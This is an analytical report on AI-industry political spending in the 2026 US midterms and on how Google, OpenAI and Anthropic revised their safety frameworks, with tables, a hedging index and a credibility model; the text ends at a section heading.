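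The network spent $18.8 million in support of Republicans and $10.6 million in support of Democrats, so the index by dollars is

H = 1 − |18.8 − 10.6| / (18.8 + 10.6) = 0.72.

Corporate donors in the study by Christensen and colleagues averaged 0.624. Leading the Future was about as balanced as a typical corporate donor, though the comparison is rough because the study covered direct gifts over six years. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, made a separate count shortly before the election and found almost the same split, with $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats.

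The index is higher when measured by dollars because Think Big spent more per candidate, an average of about $660,000 compared with $570,000 for each Republican. One Republican, Darline Graham of South Carolina, received $5.2 million. Without her, the gap would be wider and the index by dollars would be 0.88.

Neither figure includes the campaign against Bores, which took 43% of Think Big's spending. If the campaign counts as money spent in Democratic politics, each party's share is $18.8 million and the index is 1. Counting it as money against the Democratic Party would lower the index to 0.56, but that would be misleading because attacking a Democrat in a primary helps another Democrat.

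The network's spending also shifted towards Republicans over time. By July, according to Citation Needed, it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, a Republican share of 56%. From then until the election, $9.5 million of the $12.9 million it spent, or 74%, supported Republicans. A donor who wanted insurance against a change of power would have moved towards the Democrats as their prospects improved. About $4 million of the later Republican money supported Graham, but most of the remaining spending also supported Republicans. Rouhandeh's explanation, that the industry was desperate to keep its allies in an increasingly hostile climate, fits the late spending better than hedging does.

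### Why the network avoided close races

Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. Sledge calculated that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He and the observers he interviewed attributed this caution to public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. In a September CNN poll that Rouhandeh cites, more than three quarters of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

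Hedging is another possible explanation. A donor can help a friendly candidate in a primary without affecting which party wins the seat, or please the likely winner of a safe seat without seriously threatening the other party. But in a close general election, helping one party's candidate antagonizes the other party, which may be about to take control of Congress. A network that wants allies in both parties has good reason to stay out of such races, however popular its industry is.

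South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. American Mission supported Lindsey Graham and then Darline Graham, according to Citation Needed. Darline Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

### The November results

Wins in safe and competitive races should be counted separately, because almost any donor can back a winner in a safe seat. White's *Election results* classes a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes super PACs from the two industries as "undefeated in races they were always going to win". Think Big spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat whose seat forecasters considered solidly Democratic.

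The competitive races went badly for both the crypto and AI industries. On the morning after the vote, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats in the twelve of these races that news organisations had called. Most of the money in the twelve races came from crypto, including more than $64 million spent on a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Five of the twelve involved one of the two AI networks.

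| Race | What the network did | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
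| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future lost both of its races, while Public First won two of three. Five races are too few to show that voters preferred one network's policies, and four other races were still too close to call. A forecast based on party alone, with every Republican losing, would have been right in four of the five. The AI money behind losing Republicans in the Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate races came from a separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, so those defeats don't count toward either network's record.

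AI may still have contributed to the Democratic victory. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). If that anger cost Republicans votes, the network's late move towards them was poorly timed.

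Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates its case, since its own candidate lost in Alabama and many of Leading the Future's allies won safe seats. Leading the Future had a different goal. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in the summer that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and allies in safe seats serve that goal because their votes in Congress count as much as any other member's. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, and only one had lost. But Public First had done almost as well, with ten winners in eleven races. Both networks could report such records because a group that backs likely winners will usually win, whether or not its money helps.

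Fairshake's high win rate came mostly from races its candidates were expected to win. It told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money had gone to losing candidates. In October, before the vote, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

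### What the donors insured

Leading the Future hedged between the parties but kept its main policy throughout. At its launch, its leaders attacked "a patchwork of regulation", and in July 2026 Vlasto was still asking for a consistent national framework. His tone had softened, and he denied opposing state laws, citing the network's support for the final RAISE Act. But the network kept demanding a single national standard even as the Democrats' prospects improved and the industry faced a backlash. By the test set out earlier, that looks more like conviction, or a stable commercial interest, than a hedged position.

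The donors therefore funded both parties so that they would have allies to argue for a national standard whichever party controlled Congress. The arms' mission statements contain no request that candidates hold AI companies to their safety promises. The network's slogan is compatible with a national law that could do so by turning voluntary pledges into legal duties, but also with one that would remove state penalties and put little in their place.

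Leading the Future's treatment of the RAISE Act is better evidence of which law it would prefer. It opposed the legislator who wanted stronger reporting requirements and larger penalties, and it accepted the act once both had been weakened. In the earlier formula, smaller penalties reduce L, the loss from being punished. Weaker reporting requirements reduce q, the chance of punishment, because broken promises are harder to discover. Both changes give companies less reason to keep a safety pledge, although the final act still gives them more reason than no law would.

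The political insurance also did not belong to the companies that had made the pledges. Two thirds of the super PACs' money came from the founders of a venture capital firm, which has no frontier models of its own to test or delay. The Brockmans supplied most of the rest. OpenAI says it gave nothing, and it endorsed stricter state laws in 2026 while the network was still spending the Brockmans' money. Whether OpenAI keeps a promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on its own reasons for doing so, and those would be no stronger if every candidate the network backed had won.

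The network ended the election with just over $20 million. It will need Democratic votes to win a national standard from the new Congress. Ted Lieu, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". The Democrats the network backed who won seats could help it negotiate, but in return it may have to accept the kind of binding safety rules that it spent $8 million opposing in New York.

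## Anthropic: paying for regulation while working with both parties

The network around Public First Action, a nonprofit to which Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026, was Leading the Future's main opponent in the midterms. Anthropic develops the Claude models, competes directly with OpenAI and says governments should regulate companies like itself. It made the gifts while Republicans controlled the federal government, and that year it was also in dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models. The company therefore had something to lose by asking for regulation, and its record can help show whether political spending makes safety promises more believable.

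### The gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February. The company argued that AI was improving faster than policy, that no federal framework was expected, and that "vast resources" had flowed to political groups opposed to safeguards. It also cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

Former House members Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action as a 501(c)(4), according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In February, Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) described two linked super PACs: Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. By April the network had a third super PAC, Public First.

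Anthropic listed four policies that the group would promote:

- transparency rules for the companies that build the most powerful models
- a federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, was one of the first politicians the group backed. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) noted that she had opposed an attempt in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws. Her opposition explains the group's choice better than her party does.

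On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million and called for stronger regulation than it had before, saying transparency alone was insufficient. It wanted developers of the most dangerous models to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It also wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic attributed its greater urgency to recent progress, including its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

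Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given about a quarter of the total by then. Its second gift would have raised its share to about 40% if nobody else had given in the meantime.

### Money that could not pay for elections

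Early reports described the February gift as campaign money. Reuters wrote that Anthropic would spend it to back political candidates, and Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* linked it to congressional races. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. The company's July statement said that neither gift could be used to influence federal, state or local races.

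Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The company may have imposed it to stay within the law. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier news reports in the two months since the announcement. Transformer argued that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors believed the group had a very rich backer for its campaigns. Anthropic asks for transparency rules, so it should expect criticism for leaving that impression in place.

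The restriction limits what Anthropic's money can fund, but it may still allow advertisements that praise a politician by name. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to urge him to support AI safeguards. Such an advertisement can count as public education because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

Restricted gifts can also let a nonprofit spend more of other donors' money on politics. Nonprofits of this kind have usually read the tax rules as requiring them to spend less than half their money on politics. If Public First Action spent $40 million from Anthropic on education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under that limit. Without Anthropic's gifts, it would first have to find the $40 million for education elsewhere. Transformer cautioned that the real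 limit may be well below half, which would make the effect smaller.

Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that groups and individuals who favour AI safety rules had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October. If Public First Action respected the restriction, none of Anthropic's $40 million is in that figure. The total includes donations from an OpenAI researcher and money from other organisations. One of these, the Guardrails Alliance, is backed by technology workers and had raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he gave to candidates of both parties because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence.

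### What Anthropic's people gave

Anthropic's employees gave $5.29 million of their own money to AI-related campaigns and committees, according to Transformer's tally of federal filings. Unlike the company's gifts, this money could be spent on elections. Six contributions to the Public First super PAC account for $3.15 million, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May. His gift was personal, like Greg Brockman's gifts, and calls for the same caution about treating it as the company's. But Mission Local found that Amodei and his employees supported the same committees, whereas the OpenAI employees who gave the most supported Alex Bores against a network funded by Brockman, their company's president.

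The employees also gave about $780,000 directly to seven candidates, all Democrats. The largest sums went to Bores, to Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, and to Manny Rutinel in Colorado. In October, Public First Action backed Wiener's campaign for Congress with another $3 million, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026).

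The network's two party-specific super PACs received nearly equal amounts from Anthropic's staff: $105,000 for the Republican one and $100,000 for the Democratic one. Almost all of this came from one researcher, Jan Leike, who gave $100,000 to each. Counting only those two committees and the seven candidates, the hedging index in dollars is

H = 1 − |105 − 880| / (105 + 880) = 0.21.

Anthropic staff's donations were therefore much less balanced between the parties than those of Leading the Future, which scored 0.72 by dollars. Most staff donors appear to have given out of conviction, since employees trying to protect the company would have given more to Republicans. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* suggests that many were influenced by effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where they expect to do the most good.

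Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown's donations included $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). Transformer's tally leaves out the $250,000 because the Senate Leadership Fund is not an AI group. Adding it would raise the index to 0.57, although other employees may also have given to groups outside the tally.

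The company also set up an ordinary corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, on 3 April. It will give to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer counted $360,074 in contributions to the PAC.

| Gift in 2026 | From | Can it pay for campaigns? |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million to Public First Action | Anthropic | No |
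| $3.15 million to the Public First super PAC | Amodei and employees | Yes |
| $780,000 to seven Democratic candidates | Employees | Yes |
| $360,074 to AnthroPAC | Employees | Yes |
| $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund | Brown | Yes |

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Two weeks after the first gift, Anthropic's relations with the administration collapsed. The company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon announced that it was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to military systems. Anthropic sued in March, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

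Anthropic lost its standing as a military supplier because of the refusal and spent months in litigation. The refusal is stronger evidence of commitment than the donations are, because the company kept a restriction after the consequences had become clear. A company that valued its restrictions only as publicity would have had good reason to drop them in February.

There are limits to what the refusal proves. Anthropic may have expected to lose more by giving in, since customers had chosen it for its reputation and researchers could have resigned. In the earlier formula, R, the loss of reputation from breaking a promise, would then be large. That motive would still make the promise dependable, but only while customers and employees care about it. Shultz thinks Amodei was right to hold his position but faults him for restricting too little and for urging a harder line against China. The dispute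 also concerned how a customer may use a model, whereas keeping a promise to delay a model that fails a safety test could let a rival overtake the company in every market at once.

### Repairing relations with Republicans

In April, while the lawsuit was pending, Anthropic began building ties to the party that had punished it. It formed AnthroPAC at the start of the month, and Amodei met senior White House officials mid-month. Brown's wife, the entrepreneur Michelle Valentine, made more than half a dozen maximum-size donations that month. Shultz found no earlier gifts from her to federal candidates.

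Brown became the company's informal channel to the White House. He and Valentine bought a house in Washington and privately described themselves as allies of the Republican Party, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile that Shultz quotes. But Brown's only earlier federal donations were $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democratic candidate in Virginia in 2021 and $2,900 to another in Oregon in 2022. These sums are small, and people do change their politics, but the timing raises the same doubt as Sam Altman's praise for Trump.

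Anthropic also increased its lobbying. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, bringing its half-year total above its spending for all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

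Anthropic's conflict with the administration eased but did not end. By mid-July the United States had lifted export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner. On 29 September Amodei stood beside Trump and Mark Zuckerberg outside the West Wing after the meeting that produced the administration's accord on superintelligence, and a few days later Trump said he liked Amodei. But the appeals panel had just upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Curi wrote in mid-October that Trump's allies had opened "a new front" against Anthropic and safety advocates.

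That month Anthropic announced an effort to advise candidates for the 2028 presidential election. It wanted to reach every serious candidate "in both parties", according to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026). This effort and Anthropic's PAC fit the definition of hedging, as does Meta's recruitment of former aides to both parties.

Anthropic hedged more in its contacts with the two parties than in its policy positions. Between February and July, while it was courting the White House, it expanded its policy requests to include civil penalties and a power to block releases. A company willing to trade its policies for better treatment would have softened them, so the change looks like conviction. However, voters were growing more hostile to AI and Democrats' prospects were improving, so a company preparing for a Democratic Congress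 might have made the same change.

### When paying for regulation is a costly signal

In the earlier worked example, a firm that plans to break its pledge loses its profit of 20 under stricter rules, while an honest firm loses nothing. Suppose a firm gives 5 to a campaign for such rules. The table shows each kind of firm's gain or loss in three invented cases.

| Case | Firm that will keep its pledge | Firm that plans to break it |
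|---|---|---|
| The gift secures the rules | −5 | −25 |
| The rules also win the donor customers worth 30 from its rivals | +25 | +5 |
| As above, but the gift has only a one in ten chance of securing the rules | −2 | −4 |

In the first case the gift is informative, because it costs the insincere firm five times as much. In the second, both firms profit from giving, so either would give. The third is the most realistic, because one donor rarely determines whether Congress acts. The insincere firm's expected loss from the rules is then only 2, and goodwill worth more than 4 would repay it for the whole gift. The firm also gains goodwill from customers, employees and politicians whether or not a law passes.

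By this reasoning, Anthropic's $40 million is a weak signal on its own. Shultz cites an estimate that Brown alone is worth $15.5 billion, so the two gifts equal about a quarter of one per cent of one co-founder's fortune. The company took a larger risk by opposing preemption while selling to a government whose party had tried to block state laws, because it could not know how officials would react. Still, the Pentagon retaliated over the company's restrictions on military use, and nothing in the sequence of events ties that retaliation to the donation.

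Anthropic's proposals are a better guide to its intentions than the size of its donations. Verification would raise q, the chance that a broken pledge brings punishment, and civil penalties would raise L, the loss that follows. The power to block releases would prevent some breaches. A company that intended to break its pledges would be foolish to ask for all three unless it thought they would never become law or would hurt its rivals more.

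Anthropic called its plan the strongest from any frontier lab or policymaker. That claim is at least debatable, because the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could also have stopped a company from operating a dangerous model. Anthropic's plan does go further than OpenAI's June 2026 plan, which explicitly gave the testing body no power to block deployments.

### The charge of regulatory capture

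Regulatory capture occurs when rules that should restrain an industry come to serve the companies in it. Critics accuse AI companies of seeking this from the start by helping to write the rules. Gallagher (2026), in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, warned Democrats not to let companies fund politics and safety work when those companies want to frame regulation in their own favour. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White said more narrowly that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

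When it announced its first gift, Anthropic denied that its policies were for its own benefit, writing that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, saying that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

The second part of the reply is persuasive but incomplete. Exempting small developers would largely answer JD Vance's worry that regulation protects established companies, but the rules would still bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, Anthropic's most important competitors.

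Rules that increase scrutiny of every company can still favour one of them. If compliance costs Anthropic less than its rivals, it can face more scrutiny than before and still gain an advantage over them. There is some reason to expect this difference, because in the assessments described earlier Anthropic had the highest-scoring safety framework and was the only White House signatory to disclose a programme against insider threats. A law requiring these practices of everyone would oblige Anthropic to change less than its competitors, even if Anthropic had adopted them for good reasons.

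Anthropic's position on China serves its commercial interest more directly. Export controls on chips slow down Chinese rivals. The company also wants the government to curb distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. Curbing them would protect Anthropic's most valuable product. National security may still justify this policy, but Anthropic gives up nothing by asking for it.

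The proposed power to block releases is the hardest part to explain as regulatory capture. It would apply first to whichever company had the most capable model, and Anthropic is often that company. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon had also given it reason to fear how officials might use power over its business. An insincere company would have done better to keep to the February list of policies, which did not mention such a power.

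### Evidence that would separate the readings

Self-interest and sincerity can both lead Anthropic to support rules that burden its rivals more, so rules that would hurt Anthropic most are better evidence of its motives. Outside inspection of how companies protect their model weights might be one such rule, if inspectors found Anthropic's security weaker than its published policies suggest. If Anthropic supported that rule in the legislature before it was certain to pass, its support would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain a competitive advantage.

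AnthroPAC's gifts can also help show whether it is seeking allies for safety rules or buying access. If it wants allies, it should fund members of both parties who support those rules, including some who are likely to lose. If it is buying access, it should choose recipients by their committee seats and chances of winning, as Teso and Snyder found that business donors often do. Brown's gift to the Senate Leadership Fund looks like buying access, because the fund does not choose its candidates by their views on AI.

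While Anthropic was paying for a campaign to regulate the industry, it was also among the companies that the Future of Life Institute found had weakened earlier pledges to pause. Critics can reasonably see a company asking for rules in public while loosening its own. But a company may also drop a promise to pause alone because its rivals would not stop, and want a law that stops them all for the same reason. If that was Anthropic's motive, it should ask Congress to impose on every developer the pause that it no longer promises by itself. Its July proposal would do part of this by letting a government slow or block the deployment of a dangerous model, but it does not mention a power to stop a company from training one.

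## Company safety frameworks rewritten in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally in February 2026, when it rewrote the safety framework it had first published in 2023. Google and OpenAI had loosened their own promises in the first three months of Donald Trump's second term, when their leaders were on good terms with him. Anthropic made its change during a dispute with his administration, so comparing the revisions can help separate political motives from competitive ones.

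| Company and date | Earlier promise | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 4 February 2025 | A list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance | A promise of "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Safeguards that did not depend on what rivals did | Safeguards that it may adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | No training or release of a model without adequate safeguards | Plans of its own, recommendations for the whole industry, and a duty to delay only in certain situations |

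### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a Defense Department contract. According to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the privacy group EPIC, Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that these promises appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Google ruled out only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

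Google removed the passage on 4 February 2025. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) quoted the replacement, in which Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Outsiders could check Google's old promise fairly easily, because building a targeting system for a weapon would have broken it however carefully Google did the work. The new principles allow Google to build the same system if it considers its own oversight appropriate. The new promises of oversight and due diligence don't rule out any use, although they apply to every product, while the old list covered only a few uses.

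In a blog post giving the company's reasons, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google senior vice president James Manyika argued that the technology had evolved since 2018 and that democracies should lead in a "global competition" for AI leadership that was already under way. Fortune (2025) reported that when a news agency asked about the dropped promises, Google pointed to this post, which did not mention them. The Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to Google that the post addressed the subject only with a "vague" commitment to pursue AI responsibly.

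### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed not to release a model whose risk it still rated "high" after adding safeguards, and it made no exception for competitors' actions. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

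In its announcement, OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first:

- rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's

The third condition is weaker than it looks, because a second system that helps criminals plan cyberattacks adds less risk than the first. After a rival released such a system, OpenAI could truthfully conclude that releasing its own made little difference, and so could the next company. The fourth condition would still require OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but the rival's safeguards would become the baseline for everyone.

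OpenAI also made tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy optional rather than required, according to Fortune. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, criticized the revision. The revised framework required more disclosure. OpenAI had already been reporting on what its models could do, and it now promised to release those reports with each new model, along with Safeguards Reports on how well its protections worked. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, competition was already changing the company's practice before the new clause allowed for it.

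### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. According to the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the company's scaling outran its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering both development and deployment. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept this promise.

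Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) split its safety measures into two lists. The first contains measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. The second contains those it thinks every leading developer should take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans for AI that could double the speed of AI progress. It recommends that any developer of such a system show that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also prevent its own staff, up to the chief executive, from bypassing its internal rules. For itself, Anthropic has the more modest plan of researching stronger security, keeping complete logs of important development work, testing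 its models' behaviour, and publishing results.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither situation covers a close race in which one company has weak safeguards, the case Anthropic considered likely enough to prepare for.

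Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must disclose when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are no safer. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must read the full version and publish an assessment. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets "rather than hard commitments".

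Anthropic has met at least one demanding goal on the roadmap. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that would match everything found by the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, by its own judgment, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside submissions. A target with no penalty for missing it can therefore still produce work, at least when the work doesn't require the company to hold back a product.

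### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to a combination of three problems. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" about whether models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

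The second problem Anthropic cited was "an anti-regulatory political climate". It also wrote in the announcement that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that "safety-oriented discussions have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", but it did not name a president or a party.

The third was that no company could meet the requirements at higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted, Anthropic mentioned "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective regulation.

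Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. By its own account, Anthropic knew when it wrote the first policy that it probably could not provide some later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would have begun to coordinate by then. It made the promise anyway and withdrew it before it had to choose whether to pause for any of its models, which is an example of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

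Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The broader conclusion goes too far, because the earlier policy had pushed Anthropic to develop filters against weapons-related requests, which it put into use in May 2025 and promised in version 3.0 to maintain or improve. Anthropic kept the commitments it could meet alone and dropped the one that might have made it lose its position in the market.

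### Reaching the threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. According to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

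Version 3.0 contains no automatic pause for a company in a close race, so none followed. But on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but said that developers had to slow down.

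Anthropic had thus gone further than its written policy required. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It is equally free to resume, and Amodei said the company still hoped to formalise its recent steps. Customers and rivals can see whether Anthropic releases a model, so this pause is easier to check than most safety measures. They can less easily tell whether it continues to train stronger models for its own use.

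### Politics or competition?

| Change | Political setting | Competition and money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Biden in office; election three weeks away | – |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 4 February 2025 | 15 days after Trump's inauguration | DeepSeek had released its low-cost model in January |
| OpenAI adds the clause on rivals, 15 April 2025 | Three months into Trump's term | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March; OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round on 31 March |
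| Anthropic's version 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dispute with the Pentagon; midterms eight months away | 12 days after a $30 billion funding round |
| Anthropic pauses releases, 30 November 2026 | Four weeks after Democrats won Congress | Ten days after it completed its share sale |

The dates alone are weak evidence of why the companies revised their frameworks. Trump took office in the same month that DeepSeek alarmed American developers, so Google's timing is consistent with either political or competitive pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic each revised their frameworks within about two weeks of raising money, but leading AI companies raise money so often that this could easily be coincidence.

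The companies' political ties are more informative. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause, and those four had very different relations with the administration, whereas a wish to please Trump should have moved only the companies closest to him. Google, Meta and OpenAI's chief executive had all donated to Trump's inauguration. Anthropic dropped its pledge twelve days after announcing its first donation to Public First Action, and in the same month it refused the Pentagon's demands over military use. A company seeking Trump's favour would have given way on the military restrictions, which his officials cared about, and could have kept its pledge to pause, which they had not asked it to drop.

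This points towards competition but does not rule out politics, because the four companies shared a political climate as well as a market. No federal law was in prospect, so each could expect its rivals to carry on if it stopped. In the earlier formula, this means weak regulation raises B, the gain from breaking a pledge, as well as lowering q, the chance of a penalty. Anthropic's second and third reasons are therefore closely connected, since the political climate mattered to the company mainly because it left competition unrestrained.

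Some loosening began before Trump returned to office. Anthropic's revision history (2026) shows that version 2.0 of its policy, issued under Biden, extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after the company had finished one round three days late. That version also replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from danger. Anthropic tightened the policy in April 2026, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, by giving its trustees powers over outside review. Neither change fits a simple account in which safety commitments weaken or strengthen depending on the party in power.

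Google dropped its restriction on military use in 2025, while Anthropic kept its own in 2026 and lost its standing as a military supplier. Government business explains Google's decision better than the race to build better models does, because a ban on weapons work does little to slow a company's next model. Trump's return was at most part of the cause. Google adopted the restriction during his first term and was already trying to win back the Pentagon under Biden, according to a 2021 *Wired* article cited in Senator Markey's letter.

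The November pause is the hardest change to explain because three possible causes came within a month: Democrats won Congress, Anthropic met its own threshold, and it raised a great deal of money by selling shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from the sale. Announcing a pause beforehand might have lowered the share price, and afterwards the company could more easily afford one. Only the threshold concerns safety, and Anthropic had disclosed it to investors before they bought. The evidence so far does not show which cause mattered most.

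### Who can change a framework

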